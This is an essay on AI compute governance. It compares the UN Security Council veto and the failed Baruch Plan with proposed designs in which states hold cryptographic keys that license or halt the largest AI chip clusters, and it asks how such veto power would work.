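# The UN Security Council Veto as a Precedent for State-Held AI Compute Keys

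## How the Security Council veto works and what a compute key would be

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and is responsible for keeping international peace. Five are permanent members, and each can defeat almost any decision by voting against it, a power known as the veto. Some AI governance researchers have proposed a similar arrangement in which a small group of states would hold cryptographic keys. The largest AI computing clusters would not run, or would not accept new rules, without signatures made with those keys. Would the states holding them behave as the Council's permanent members have?

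No such group of key holders exists, so nobody can answer by observing one, but the Council has a record that goes back to 1946. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) counts 318 vetoes up to September 2025. The more closely the two mechanisms match, the more of that record applies to keys.

### The Council's voting rule

Article 23 of the UN Charter gives the permanent seats to China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, known as the P5. (The text still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union.) The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. These elected members have no veto and cannot run for immediate re-election.

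A Council vote matters more than a vote in most international bodies because all UN members agree, under Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions. They have no legal right to opt out of decisions they dislike. The strongest decisions come under Chapter VII. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order every member state to apply sanctions, such as an arms embargo, and it can authorise military force.

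Article 27 gives each member one vote. On procedural matters, such as the agenda of a meeting, any nine yes votes are enough. On everything else, a draft needs nine yes votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". That phrase, on which the great powers insisted in 1945, creates the veto, although the article never uses the word. The article also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on its peaceful settlement.

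A substantive draft can fail because fewer than nine members support it, or because a permanent member votes no even though nine or more support it. The veto changes the outcome only in the second case.

A Security Council meeting on 17 September 2026 included both a procedural dispute and a substantive vote. The United States wanted to extend the mandate of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran. Russia and China objected to holding the discussion, arguing that the agenda item no longer existed. Because the agenda is a procedural matter, they could not veto the discussion, and the meeting went ahead. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, the draft resolution then received eleven yes votes, two more than it needed, with two abstentions. It failed because the two no votes came from Russia and China,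 which could veto a substantive resolution.

### Why an abstention is not a veto

Taken literally, "the concurring votes of the permanent members" seems to require five yes votes. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020), an update to their handbook on Council procedure, reports that the future permanent members gave other delegations that impression at the 1945 San Francisco conference, which drafted the Charter, and that some early legal commentators read the article the same way. In private, however, the five had not agreed on what effect a voluntary abstention would have.

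The Council's early practice quickly settled that a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto. On 29 April 1946 the Council voted on a draft about Spain. The Soviet representative said that a no vote from him would make adoption impossible, then abstained, and the draft passed as resolution 4. On 1 August 1947 the British representative announced that he would abstain on a draft about Indonesia and did not want anyone to treat this as a veto. The Council's president, a Syrian, answered that it was by then established that "an abstention is not considered a veto". No member challenged him. By the end of 1948 China, France and the United States had each abstained on resolutions that passed.

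The International Court of Justice addressed the effect of abstentions while answering a different question. In 1970 the Council asked it what legal consequences followed from South Africa's continued presence in Namibia after the General Assembly had terminated the mandate for the territory. South Africa objected that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained when the Council voted to send it. The Court rejected this objection in one paragraph of *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), relying on what states had done. Council presidents and members, particularly the permanent ones, had consistently treated a voluntary abstention as no bar to adoption, and UN members had generally accepted this. The judges wrote that to block a resolution, "a permanent member has only to cast a negative vote". Advisory opinions are not formally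 binding, but Sievers and Daws report that this reading is now considered definitive.

The original Article 27, reproduced in a United Nations survey of Charter practice, required seven yes votes to pass a resolution. The Council then had eleven members, six of them elected, so at least one permanent member had to vote yes. After the Council was enlarged in 1965, it had ten elected members and required nine votes, so the elected members could in principle pass a resolution alone. They did so in December 1973, when a draft on a Middle East peace conference received ten yes votes and became resolution 344, while four permanent members abstained and China took no part in the vote. In January 2020, a resolution on aid crossings into Syria passed with France as the only permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining.

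### Western Sahara, 2025 and 2026

Morocco annexed Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony, in 1975, and the Polisario Front has sought independence for it. A UN mission had been there since 1991 to monitor a ceasefire and prepare a referendum, which never took place. The mission's mandate was due to expire on 31 October 2026, and on 30 October the Council had two drafts before it.

The American draft would have closed the mission in April 2027, replaced it with a political mission, and affirmed that autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty was the only feasible solution. It won eleven votes, but Russia vetoed it. China, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Shang (2026), *俄美互投反对票 安理会未能延长西撒特派团任期*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The Russian draft would have extended the existing mandate for a year. It got three yes votes, eleven abstentions and a no from the United States. Lederer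 (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, points out that the American vote was not needed as a veto, since the draft was six votes short of the nine it needed. The mandate lapsed, and on 1 November the UN Secretary-General announced that the mission would end, according to Reuters' *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026).

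A year earlier, the Council had adopted an American draft on the same mission. The meeting record, the United Nations' *Western Sahara* (2025), lists eleven votes in favour and none against, with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining and Algeria not taking part. The 2026 draft also received eleven yes votes, but it failed because Russia voted no instead of abstaining. The 2026 text went much further towards Morocco's position, and Russia's ambassador said he had vetoed it because it sidelined self-determination for the territory's people.

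### What a compute key would be

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its output improves. The most capable models require far too much arithmetic for one processor, so companies spread the work over many thousands of specialised chips linked together in data centres. The amount of computing power, or compute, used in training has doubled about every six months for a decade, a roughly millionfold increase, according to figures in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*. The same brief says that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Anyone can copy software and data, but the chips needed for training are physical, scarce and fairly hard to hide in such large numbers, which is why people who want to govern AI so often start with the hardware.

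The term "key" comes from digital signatures. A computer generates two linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner shares with everyone. A formula combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, a string of digits valid only for that message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature. Nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. Phones already use signatures to reject system updates that the manufacturer has not signed.

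A compute key is a private key whose signature an AI chip needs before it will run, keep running or accept new rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could enforce this requirement. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor, and everything going into or out of the chip would pass through that processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secrets and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The small processor could block the chip unless it received a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, or could require an unexpired licence for computations above a certain size. Anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states" could have authority over these rules.

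Suppose a company wants to run a cluster for another three months. It sends the key-holding states a request that lists the chips and the dates. Each state that agrees signs the request with its private key and sends the signature back. The small processor checks the signatures against the public keys in its memory, checks the date, and lets the chip work. The chip stops when the period ends unless a new licence has arrived. Because the signed message specifies the chips and dates, the company cannot reuse an old licence or pass it on to another cluster. A Council resolution, by contrast, depends on governments to carry it out after the vote.

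A compute key scheme also needs a rule for how many signatures are enough. Cryptographers call this a k-of-n rule, meaning that n parties hold keys and any k of them can authorise an action. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three of five states could authorise it, while a 5-of-5 rule requires all five to sign, so any one of them can block it. The chip can count separate signatures, or each state can hold a share of a single key, in which case any k states can use their shares to produce one signature without any state ever holding the whole key.

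No panel of states holds such keys today. The Scientific Advisory Board estimates that sophisticated on-chip verification would take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's compute. The experts whose views it reports disagree widely about whether hardware that rival states could rely on can be developed, and how hard it would be. The most optimistic think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

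### Silence in the Council and silence on a key panel

A permanent member of the Security Council can vote yes, vote no or abstain, and an abstention does not block a resolution. A chip that counts signatures cannot distinguish an abstention from a refusal, because the signature is missing in both cases. It is also missing if a state leaves the talks, loses its key or does not respond.

Some of the votes above give a sense of how much this would matter if the five permanent members held the keys and each signed only where it voted yes in the Council.

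| Vote | P5 yes | P5 no | P5 abstaining or absent | In the Council | With 3-of-5 keys | With 5-of-5 keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East conference, 1973 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Passed | Fails | Fails |
| Syria aid crossings, 2020 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Passed | Fails | Fails |
| Western Sahara, 2025 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Passed | Passes | Fails |
| Western Sahara, US draft, 2026 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Failed | Passes | Fails |

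Under a 5-of-5 key rule, all four resolutions would fail, including three that no permanent member opposed. On Western Sahara, Russia's abstention in 2025 let the resolution pass, and its veto in 2026 blocked it. A key panel would have had three signatures both times, so no threshold k would pass the first resolution and block the second.

The exercise surely overstates the number of failures, since states would behave differently under a different rule. The United Nations' *Voting System*, a public guide to the Council, says that a permanent member may abstain when it does not fully agree with a draft but does not want to veto it. Some governments in that position would presumably sign if the only alternative were to block the draft. But signing means approving the draft in the state's name, so a government could no longer tell its public or its allies that it had merely stood aside. No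 one knows how many abstentions would become signatures.

Designers could try to restore abstention, the diplomatic middle course, by letting a state sign a message that it abstains. The chip might then require fewer approvals, but a state that did nothing would still be withholding a signature. Alternatively, the chip might run unless a key holder signed an objection, so that silence meant consent, as it does in the Council. But the company running the cluster controls the cables and could keep the objection from reaching the chip. Requiring regular updates, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, would prevent this, but silence would then stop the chip.

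The Council also settled its rule on abstention through practice. A Soviet delegate abstained in 1946, a Council president made a ruling in 1947, and nobody objected, so a text that seemed to require yes votes from all five permanent members came to allow a resolution to pass when any of them abstained. A key panel could not change its rule this way. The chip would keep counting signatures under the old rule until enough states signed a new one, and any state that wanted to keep the power to block by not signing could refuse to sign the new rule too.

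## Why the great powers demanded a veto in 1945, and the atomic plan that refused one

A state that joined a key panel would give up some control over its own chips, and it would probably want a veto in return. The great powers made a similar bargain when they founded the United Nations. A year later the United States proposed an atomic control plan without a veto, and the plan failed.

### The League and the Yalta formula

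Any member of the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, could block action, and this rule led to gridlock. The United States also never joined the League. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), both failures shaped the UN. Its planners wanted fewer states to be able to block a decision and the strongest states to have a stake in the organisation's success.

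At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on a voting rule that gave only the permanent members a veto on substantive matters. This "Yalta formula" became the basis of Article 27. The National Archives' *Yalta Conference* reproduces the protocol.

The British delegate C. K. Webster later defended this formula as a marked advance on the League's Covenant, according to Papers Past's *The Powers' Veto*, a June 1945 newspaper report. He was plainly right in one respect, since the Yalta formula ended the power of a small country on the Council to stop everyone else.

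### The fight at San Francisco

Fifty countries finished the Charter at a conference between April and June 1945. The conference's four sponsors, China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, brought the Yalta formula. Many of the other delegations disliked the formula.

Australia's foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, led the opposition. Dee's *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter* quotes the New York Times calling him the "most brilliant and effective voice of the Small Powers". *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a secret cable to Australia's acting prime minister, Ben Chifley, records his argument. Evatt accepted that the great powers might need a veto over sanctions and the use of force, but he could find no good argument for one over the peaceful settlement of disputes. Under the draft text, a great power with no part in a dispute could block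 mediation even if both sides and the other ten Council members wanted it.

Fourteen delegations strongly supported him. Only five backed the sponsors on the merits, including Ukraine and Belarus, then Soviet republics. France and South Africa said they would accept the formula to keep the great powers united.

A group of smaller states then sent the sponsors 22 questions about what the veto would cover. The four sponsoring governments replied with a joint statement, which France later supported. They wrote that the permanent members "could not be expected" to take on a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred", as quoted by Security Council Report. The sponsors agreed that no single member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute. But they argued that an investigation or a recommendation might start a chain of events ending in enforcement, so the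 veto had to cover those steps too.

Tom Connally, a senator on the US delegation, put it more bluntly. He told the critics they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they could also say, "We tore up the Charter!" Then he tore up his copy of the draft.

Evatt's amendment to keep the veto out of peaceful settlement lost by twenty votes to ten, with fifteen abstentions and five delegations absent, so fewer than half the delegations had voted for what the great powers wanted. In *Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable sent minutes later, Evatt pointed out that Belgium, Canada and India had abstained after declaring support for the general Australian position. When the General Assembly debated the veto in 1946, several Latin American delegates resented the suggestion that they had abstained on Article 27 under pressure, according to a New Zealand report held by the National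 Library of New Zealand.

### The case for the veto and the objection from equality

The main argument for the veto was that no great power would join the new organisation without it, and that without the great powers the organisation would fail as the League of Nations had. The American position shows why governments took this argument seriously. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, recounts that American planners searched at length for a formula that would let the Council override at least one permanent member. They gave up because the administration would not allow the Council to order American forces into unknown future action without American consent. Nobody expected Congress to hand over so much authority to an untried organisation either.

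Defenders also argued that the veto kept the UN from starting a war between great powers. If the Council could order military action against the Soviet Union over a Soviet objection, the other members would have to fight one of the strongest armies in the world or let their order fail. Connally told the Assembly in 1946 that a decision taken against the determined opposition of permanent members would mean "war, not peace", according to the report at the National Library of New Zealand. On this view, the veto spares other countries a legal duty to go to war with a great power that attacks its neighbour, though it does nothing to restrain the attacker.

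The argument about war supports a narrower veto than the one the great powers got. It justifies a veto over force and perhaps sanctions, which Evatt was willing to concede, but not over mediation, which does not oblige anyone to send troops. The sponsors argued that mediation could start a chain of events leading to enforcement. This is not very convincing, since a permanent member could have waited and vetoed enforcement when somebody proposed it. The sponsors therefore needed the argument about membership to justify the full veto, and that argument would justify almost any condition a great power insisted on.

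Critics also objected on principle that the veto would give five members a power the rest lacked, when the UN was supposed to rest on the sovereign equality of its members. Some states added that naming the five in the Charter would make it hard for the UN to adapt as power shifted. Evatt complained that the great powers would have a veto forever, because they could also block amendments.

Defenders of the veto replied that unequal burdens justified unequal votes. The five permanent members would have to do most of the enforcing, and in return they owed something to the other members. Connally described the five in November 1946 as trustees for all members, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about equality as long as the five carry the burden. It does not answer the complaint about a fixed list, since a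 country could lose most of its power and keep its veto.

New Zealand's prime minister, Peter Fraser, argued that any big power would always have a veto in practice, whatever the Charter's rules, because it could leave the organization. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, he might have accepted the veto provisionally if another conference could revise it after five or seven years without the great powers blocking the changes. If a great power can leave anyway, a formal veto gives it less extra power than the veto's critics feared. The veto also gives it a way to object without leaving, so it has less reason to leave.

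It is unclear whether the great powers would really have stayed out of the UN without a veto. They had every reason to exaggerate how firm they were, and *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) presents the veto as avoidable. But with the League's example so recent, few delegations wanted to test whether the great powers would join without one.

### The Baruch Plan

Within a year of defending the veto, the United States asked for an exception to it. In January 1946 the General Assembly created a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to find ways to keep atomic energy peaceful. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs.

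The American proposal began as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, drafted by a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode's lessons for governing AI and other powerful technologies, calls the report the most detailed American plan of the period. The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police national atomic programmes, because making reactor fuel involves most of the steps needed to make a bomb. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium mines, the refineries and every dangerous plant. It would spread its plants across countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

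International ownership would also make violations easier to detect. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, finding anyone else running one would be an unmistakable warning.

The consultants said nothing about penalties. They assumed that a country that seized a plant would need about a year to build enough weapons to pose a serious threat, and that the other countries would go to war with it in the meantime. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, thought the warning time might be as short as three months and wanted guaranteed penalties. The consultants and the officials they advised unanimously opposed guaranteeing them, apparently because they thought penalties were politically unworkable at the time, but Truman sided with Baruch.

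Baruch presented the revised plan on 14 June 1946, in a speech that Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces in full. The Authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and it would license and inspect the rest. The treaty would set penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material fit for a bomb
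- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or operated under its licence
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one

Under the Charter, a permanent member could veto Council action against itself or an ally for any of these. Baruch rejected this, telling the Commission that "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". A country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He thought this left too little time for a long debate.

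His exception was narrower than its reputation suggests, because it applied only to atomic violations. The American delegation argued in a later memorandum that the exception left the principle of unanimity intact, because each state would consent to it by signing the treaty. The delegation also cited Article 51 of the Charter, which lets states defend themselves against armed attack without waiting for a Council vote, and suggested defining "armed attack" to include some of the steps leading up to an atomic attack.

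The order of events mattered at least as much as the voting rule. Under Baruch's plan, the Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after the control system was working. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had just two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium. It would have to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet Union would also lose its formal veto, while the United States would keep what Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a hidden one, since it could abandon the process partway through with little loss.

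### The Soviet refusal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, responded five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons, then destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees would work on exchanging scientific information and on ways to check compliance. The Council veto would remain. In July he said the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

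The Soviet government had good reason to expect to lose votes. The United States and its allies dominated the UN in 1946, and Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a Soviet physicist advising the delegation, thought any control organisation would probably be American in practice. Inspectors could also tell the American air force where the Soviet atomic plants were, and the United States would go on making bombs during the negotiations.

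Stalin's papers show that the Soviet position on inspection shifted somewhat. In November 1946 his foreign minister, Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. He suggested permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes these cables, cautions that this does not mean the two men thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

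At the end of December 1946 the Commission voted 10–0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. No member had a veto in the Commission, but the report was only a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have one. The other governments took the two abstentions as a sign of what would happen there. According to a history from OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

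The Council nevertheless sent the question back to the Commission, and the Soviet Union voted against the Commission's second report in September 1947. In May 1948 the Commission declared an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving the reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan that autumn by forty votes to six, but its endorsement was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the Commission's work ended that November.

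Removing the Council veto could not have saved the plan, because the plan needed a treaty, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. Baruch needed Soviet consent to set up a system in which the Soviet Union would have no veto.

### How much the veto clause mattered

Accounts differ on how much the clause contributed to the plan's failure. OSTI treats the Soviet Union's unwillingness to surrender its veto as a major reason, though it adds that the Soviet government's stated reason for abstaining was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Wu calls the American position on the veto a major hindrance, citing Bernhard Bechhoefer, who wrote a history of postwar arms control and thought the clause let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". Delegates could argue about the UN's founding bargain without ever getting to the substance of atomic control.

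Zaidi and Dafoe go further and call the veto strategically irrelevant. Some of Baruch's contemporaries had argued this in 1946, including Wallace, the columnist Walter Lippmann, and Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the original report. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious punishment would be war. The other countries could go to war without a Council vote, and removing the veto would not make them willing to fight.

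On this account, the plan failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. Many American officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and they expected to keep their monopoly for years. By mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda, and the Soviet Union was largely doing the same. Stalin would also probably have regarded any inspection system open enough to reassure Washington as a mortal threat.

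This seems the better reading, although the evidence is lopsided. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and this is a single case. Without the veto clause, Stalin would still have had his bomb programme, and the plan would still have had the United States give up its weapons last. The clause probably made compromise harder, because Baruch had told the American public so often that it was vital that he left himself little room to retreat.

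There is one sign that insisting on no veto had a downside. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed letting the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Nobody knows which cases it had in mind. Wu thinks the United States may have missed a chance to find out because it was holding to its original demand on the veto.

### The same demand for AI chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how states could use the tamper-proof chip hardware that Petrie and colleagues describe. In one version, the chips carry a ruleset that no one can change unless a group of states, the approvers, agrees. Under the heading "Embracing Veto Power", Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block new rules on their own, as the great powers insisted on a veto in 1945.

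The argument about membership applies well to compute keys. Aarne and Petrie point out that most goals of such a system would require some assurance that every relevant actor was following the rules. If a state with large chip factories or many data centres stayed out, the others would restrict themselves while a competitor went ahead. Such a state could therefore demand a veto for the same reason the great powers could in 1945. States with few chips would lack that leverage and could repeat Evatt's objections.

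The claim that the veto is irrelevant does not carry over to compute keys. In 1946 a vote to punish a violator would have done nothing until somebody sent an army. A properly signed ruleset changes what a chip will do as soon as the chip accepts it, without military force. A state that lost a vote might have its largest clusters barred from training new models. States would therefore have more to fear from being outvoted than the Soviet Union had under Baruch's plan, and a stronger reason to refuse to join without a veto.

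Baruch feared that a violator with a veto could block its own punishment. It could do so if punishing it required a new ruleset. But if its chips need a fresh licence every few months and every signature is required, any other signatory can punish the violator by declining to sign, and the violator's own vote cannot prevent this. Any signatory could also do the same to a state that had broken no rule. A major power that asked for a blocking vote would want to be able to stop new rules for its chips, but would certainly not want each of its rivals to be able to switch them off.

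Fraser's point about leaving would apply to some members of a key panel more than others. A country that left the UN in 1946 would have kept its army, and a country that seized one of Baruch's atomic plants might have had a bomb within a year. A state that left a key panel would keep its data centres but need new chips, because the old ones would accept only the panel's signatures and could destroy themselves if anyone opened them. A state with advanced chip factories could make replacements without the locks, so its threat to leave would be credible. A state that imported its chips might be unable to replace them, so its threat would be nearly empty. It would have to secure its veto before it installed the hardware.

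Even with a veto, a state might refuse to join. The Soviet counter-proposal of 1946 kept the veto but did not settle who would disarm first or what inspectors could see. A key panel would face a similar problem early on. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to keep a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Each government would therefore have to tell its rivals where its most valuable computers were before it got much in return, and a blocking vote on future rulesets would not change that.

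Zaidi and Dafoe list other reasons for caution about the comparison, some of which make the bargain harder for AI. Private companies do most of the work on AI, whereas governments controlled atomic energy in its first decades. More nuclear weapons add less to a country's security once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A state that was ahead in AI would therefore give up more by accepting a limit, and a state that was behind would worry more about being kept there.

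Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies lessons from the Baruch Plan to superintelligent AI, argues that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. It cites the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work on a series of partial measures in 1957. A key panel could likewise cover only the largest clusters and leave most of the world's computers alone, but the states with those clusters would be the most likely to demand a veto.

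## Designs for sharing control of AI chips among states

The power of a veto on a key panel depends on what the panel signs. A state that refuses to sign new rules leaves the old ones in place, while a state that refuses to sign permission for data centres to keep running can shut them down. Five designs published since January 2025 differ widely in what the panel signs.

### Signing new rules

Aarne and Petrie have worked out the jointly signed ruleset in the most detail. When a factory assembles a device, it stores the approvers' public keys in the small security processor beside the AI chip. The approvers, probably major states or groups of states, sign updates to the processor's firmware, the low-level software that runs it. This firmware includes the ruleset. One rule might stop the chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model had passed certain safety checks.

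Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, their companion report on the hardware, write the signature check as a short program. It works like this:

1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the update, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It takes the first signature and looks for the signer on its stored list. If the signer is not on the list, or the processor has already counted that signer, it skips the signature.
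3. Otherwise it uses the signer's public key to test whether the signature matches the fingerprint. If so, it adds the signer to its tally.
4. It repeats this with the other signatures. It accepts the update as soon as the tally reaches the required number, k, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

Suppose the five permanent members hold the keys and an update needs signatures from at least three of them (k = 3). A company submits an update with one American signature, two British ones, and a French one made for an earlier draft. The processor counts the United States and the United Kingdom once each. It does not count France, because the French signature does not match the submitted update's fingerprint. With only two of the three required states, the processor rejects the update.

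In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, every approver has to sign new rules. If one refuses, the old rules stay in force, at least until they expire. This makes it hard for some states to use the rules against others. With a lower threshold, a group of states could approve a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one rival. The drawback of unanimity is that the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be.

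An update can also change the list of approvers or the number of signatures required. If every approver has to sign, nobody can remove a member without its consent, just as nobody can remove a permanent member's veto from the UN Charter over its objection. If three of five signatures are enough, the basic program would let three states sign an update that deletes the other two. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different updates, such as a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a set range. A state negotiating for a seat would surely want its own removal to require the highest threshold.

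A state can easily prove that it approved an update by showing its signature. To prove that it did not sign, it would probably need hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its private key. Security Council members, by contrast, vote in public, so a refusal is as visible as an approval.

A more basic limit of rulesets is that a chip would have to classify a computation as dangerous or safe from technical information alone. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which provides the same technical information whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie think fully automatic rules may not be feasible for some time and suggest combining simple prohibitions with inspections and shared test results.

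A chip's owner might also refuse to install an update it disliked. Petrie and Aarne propose making the chip depend on a regularly renewed licence that names the oldest firmware version it may run. A panel that wants its rules to bind unwilling owners therefore needs some power to stop chips as well.

### Licences to keep running

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, across a chip. Each block would check licences independently of the others and control an essential function, such as addition or data routing.

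When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to the authority that grants permission. The authority signs a licence for that number and sends it back. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip becomes useless for normal computation.

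The random number prevents anyone from using a licence twice. The large number of blocks protects against physical attack, since a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

Petrie's design makes chips stop by default because an "off" signal might never reach a shielded chip in an unknown place. A broken connection could also stop legitimate users' chips, so he suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

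He leaves open who would grant the licences, and he treats approval by several parties as a possible extension. He builds the public keys into the circuits during manufacture, so that nobody can reconfigure them later. This would matter a great deal to states, because a key panel could not replace a member's key on chips already in use, however much the balance of power had shifted. Evatt's complaint about a permanent list of great powers would then apply to the chips as well.

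Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every authorisation key would permanently disable the chips, and he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. If every state on a panel had to sign, losing a single state's key would have the same effect.

Aarne and Petrie discuss two ways of sharing a licensing power among states, with opposite effects. In one, a licence from any member of a group of major states is enough. A company's chips would switch off only if every member refused a licence, so one state could keep chips running that all the others wanted to stop. The Council's veto works in much the same way, since one permanent member can protect a country from sanctions that the other fourteen members want.

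Alternatively, each bloc of states could have the power to disable much of the others' compute. Aarne and Petrie call this the simplest form of mutual veto and do not expect blocs to use it regularly. This power would give a state falling behind in AI some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Permanent members of the Security Council have no comparable power, because a veto can stop the Council from giving an order but cannot close another country's factories.

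A narrower veto might cover only new kinds of training runs that go beyond the current frontier, or a large expansion in the use of existing models. Aarne and Petrie think this would be harder to build. It would probably be easier for states to accept, because a dispute would delay the next model without stopping services that already rely on AI.

Licences could also help with missing chips. A government might claim that chips were lost in transit while secretly running them. If the other states could deny those chips a licence, they would have less reason to worry about whether the claim was true. This only works if the government that reported the loss cannot license the chips alone, so it would fail under the rule that any one signature is enough.

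### A pause for every chip at once

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a licence that would prevent key holders from singling anyone out. His January post on speeding up defensive technologies, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), suggests putting a trusted chip in all industrial-scale AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received a weekly signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military affiliation.

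The same three signatures would unlock every machine in the world, so the bodies issuing them could not license one data centre without licensing all of them. The hardware could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter.

The aim is a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years in an emergency. Buterin would go this far only if he became convinced that legal liability for harm caused by AI was not enough. He considers both liability and the pause temporary measures, since five years from now a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

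Any one of the three bodies could stop the world's industrial AI hardware within about a week by not signing. No state would hold a key directly, so a state's power would depend on how each body made decisions. Buterin does not name the bodies. If one of them were the Security Council, and each signature needed a substantive resolution, a single permanent member could shut the hardware down by voting no.

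All-or-nothing signatures make the power to stop AI chips harder to abuse. Petrie's licences each cover one block on one chip, so key holders could stop a rival's data centres and keep their own running. Under Buterin's design, they would have to stop their own as well. Buterin also expects all-or-nothing signatures to make it harder for governments to exempt their armed forces, as they usually do when they regulate AI.

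The protection is uneven, though, because a country with few AI chips could threaten a global pause while having little to lose from one. The design would also be a poor response to one reckless company, because the bodies could stop that company only by stopping everyone else too.

### An off-switch for a minority of states

States could also block each other's AI projects without any keys. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage a rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance. They compare it to nuclear deterrence, where each side knows that attacking would bring about its own ruin. Aarne and Petrie see each bloc's power to disable the others' chips as a less explosive version of the same arrangement.

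A "multi-sovereign" version of this deterrence, proposed in 2026, would give part of the job to an international organisation, which would gather most frontier compute into a few secure sites and supervise AI development there. It could punish violations by restricting a state's access to models or compute. Separately, a large enough minority of member states could together trigger a remote off-switch. The suggested threshold of about 30% is only an illustration, and it could be higher than half.

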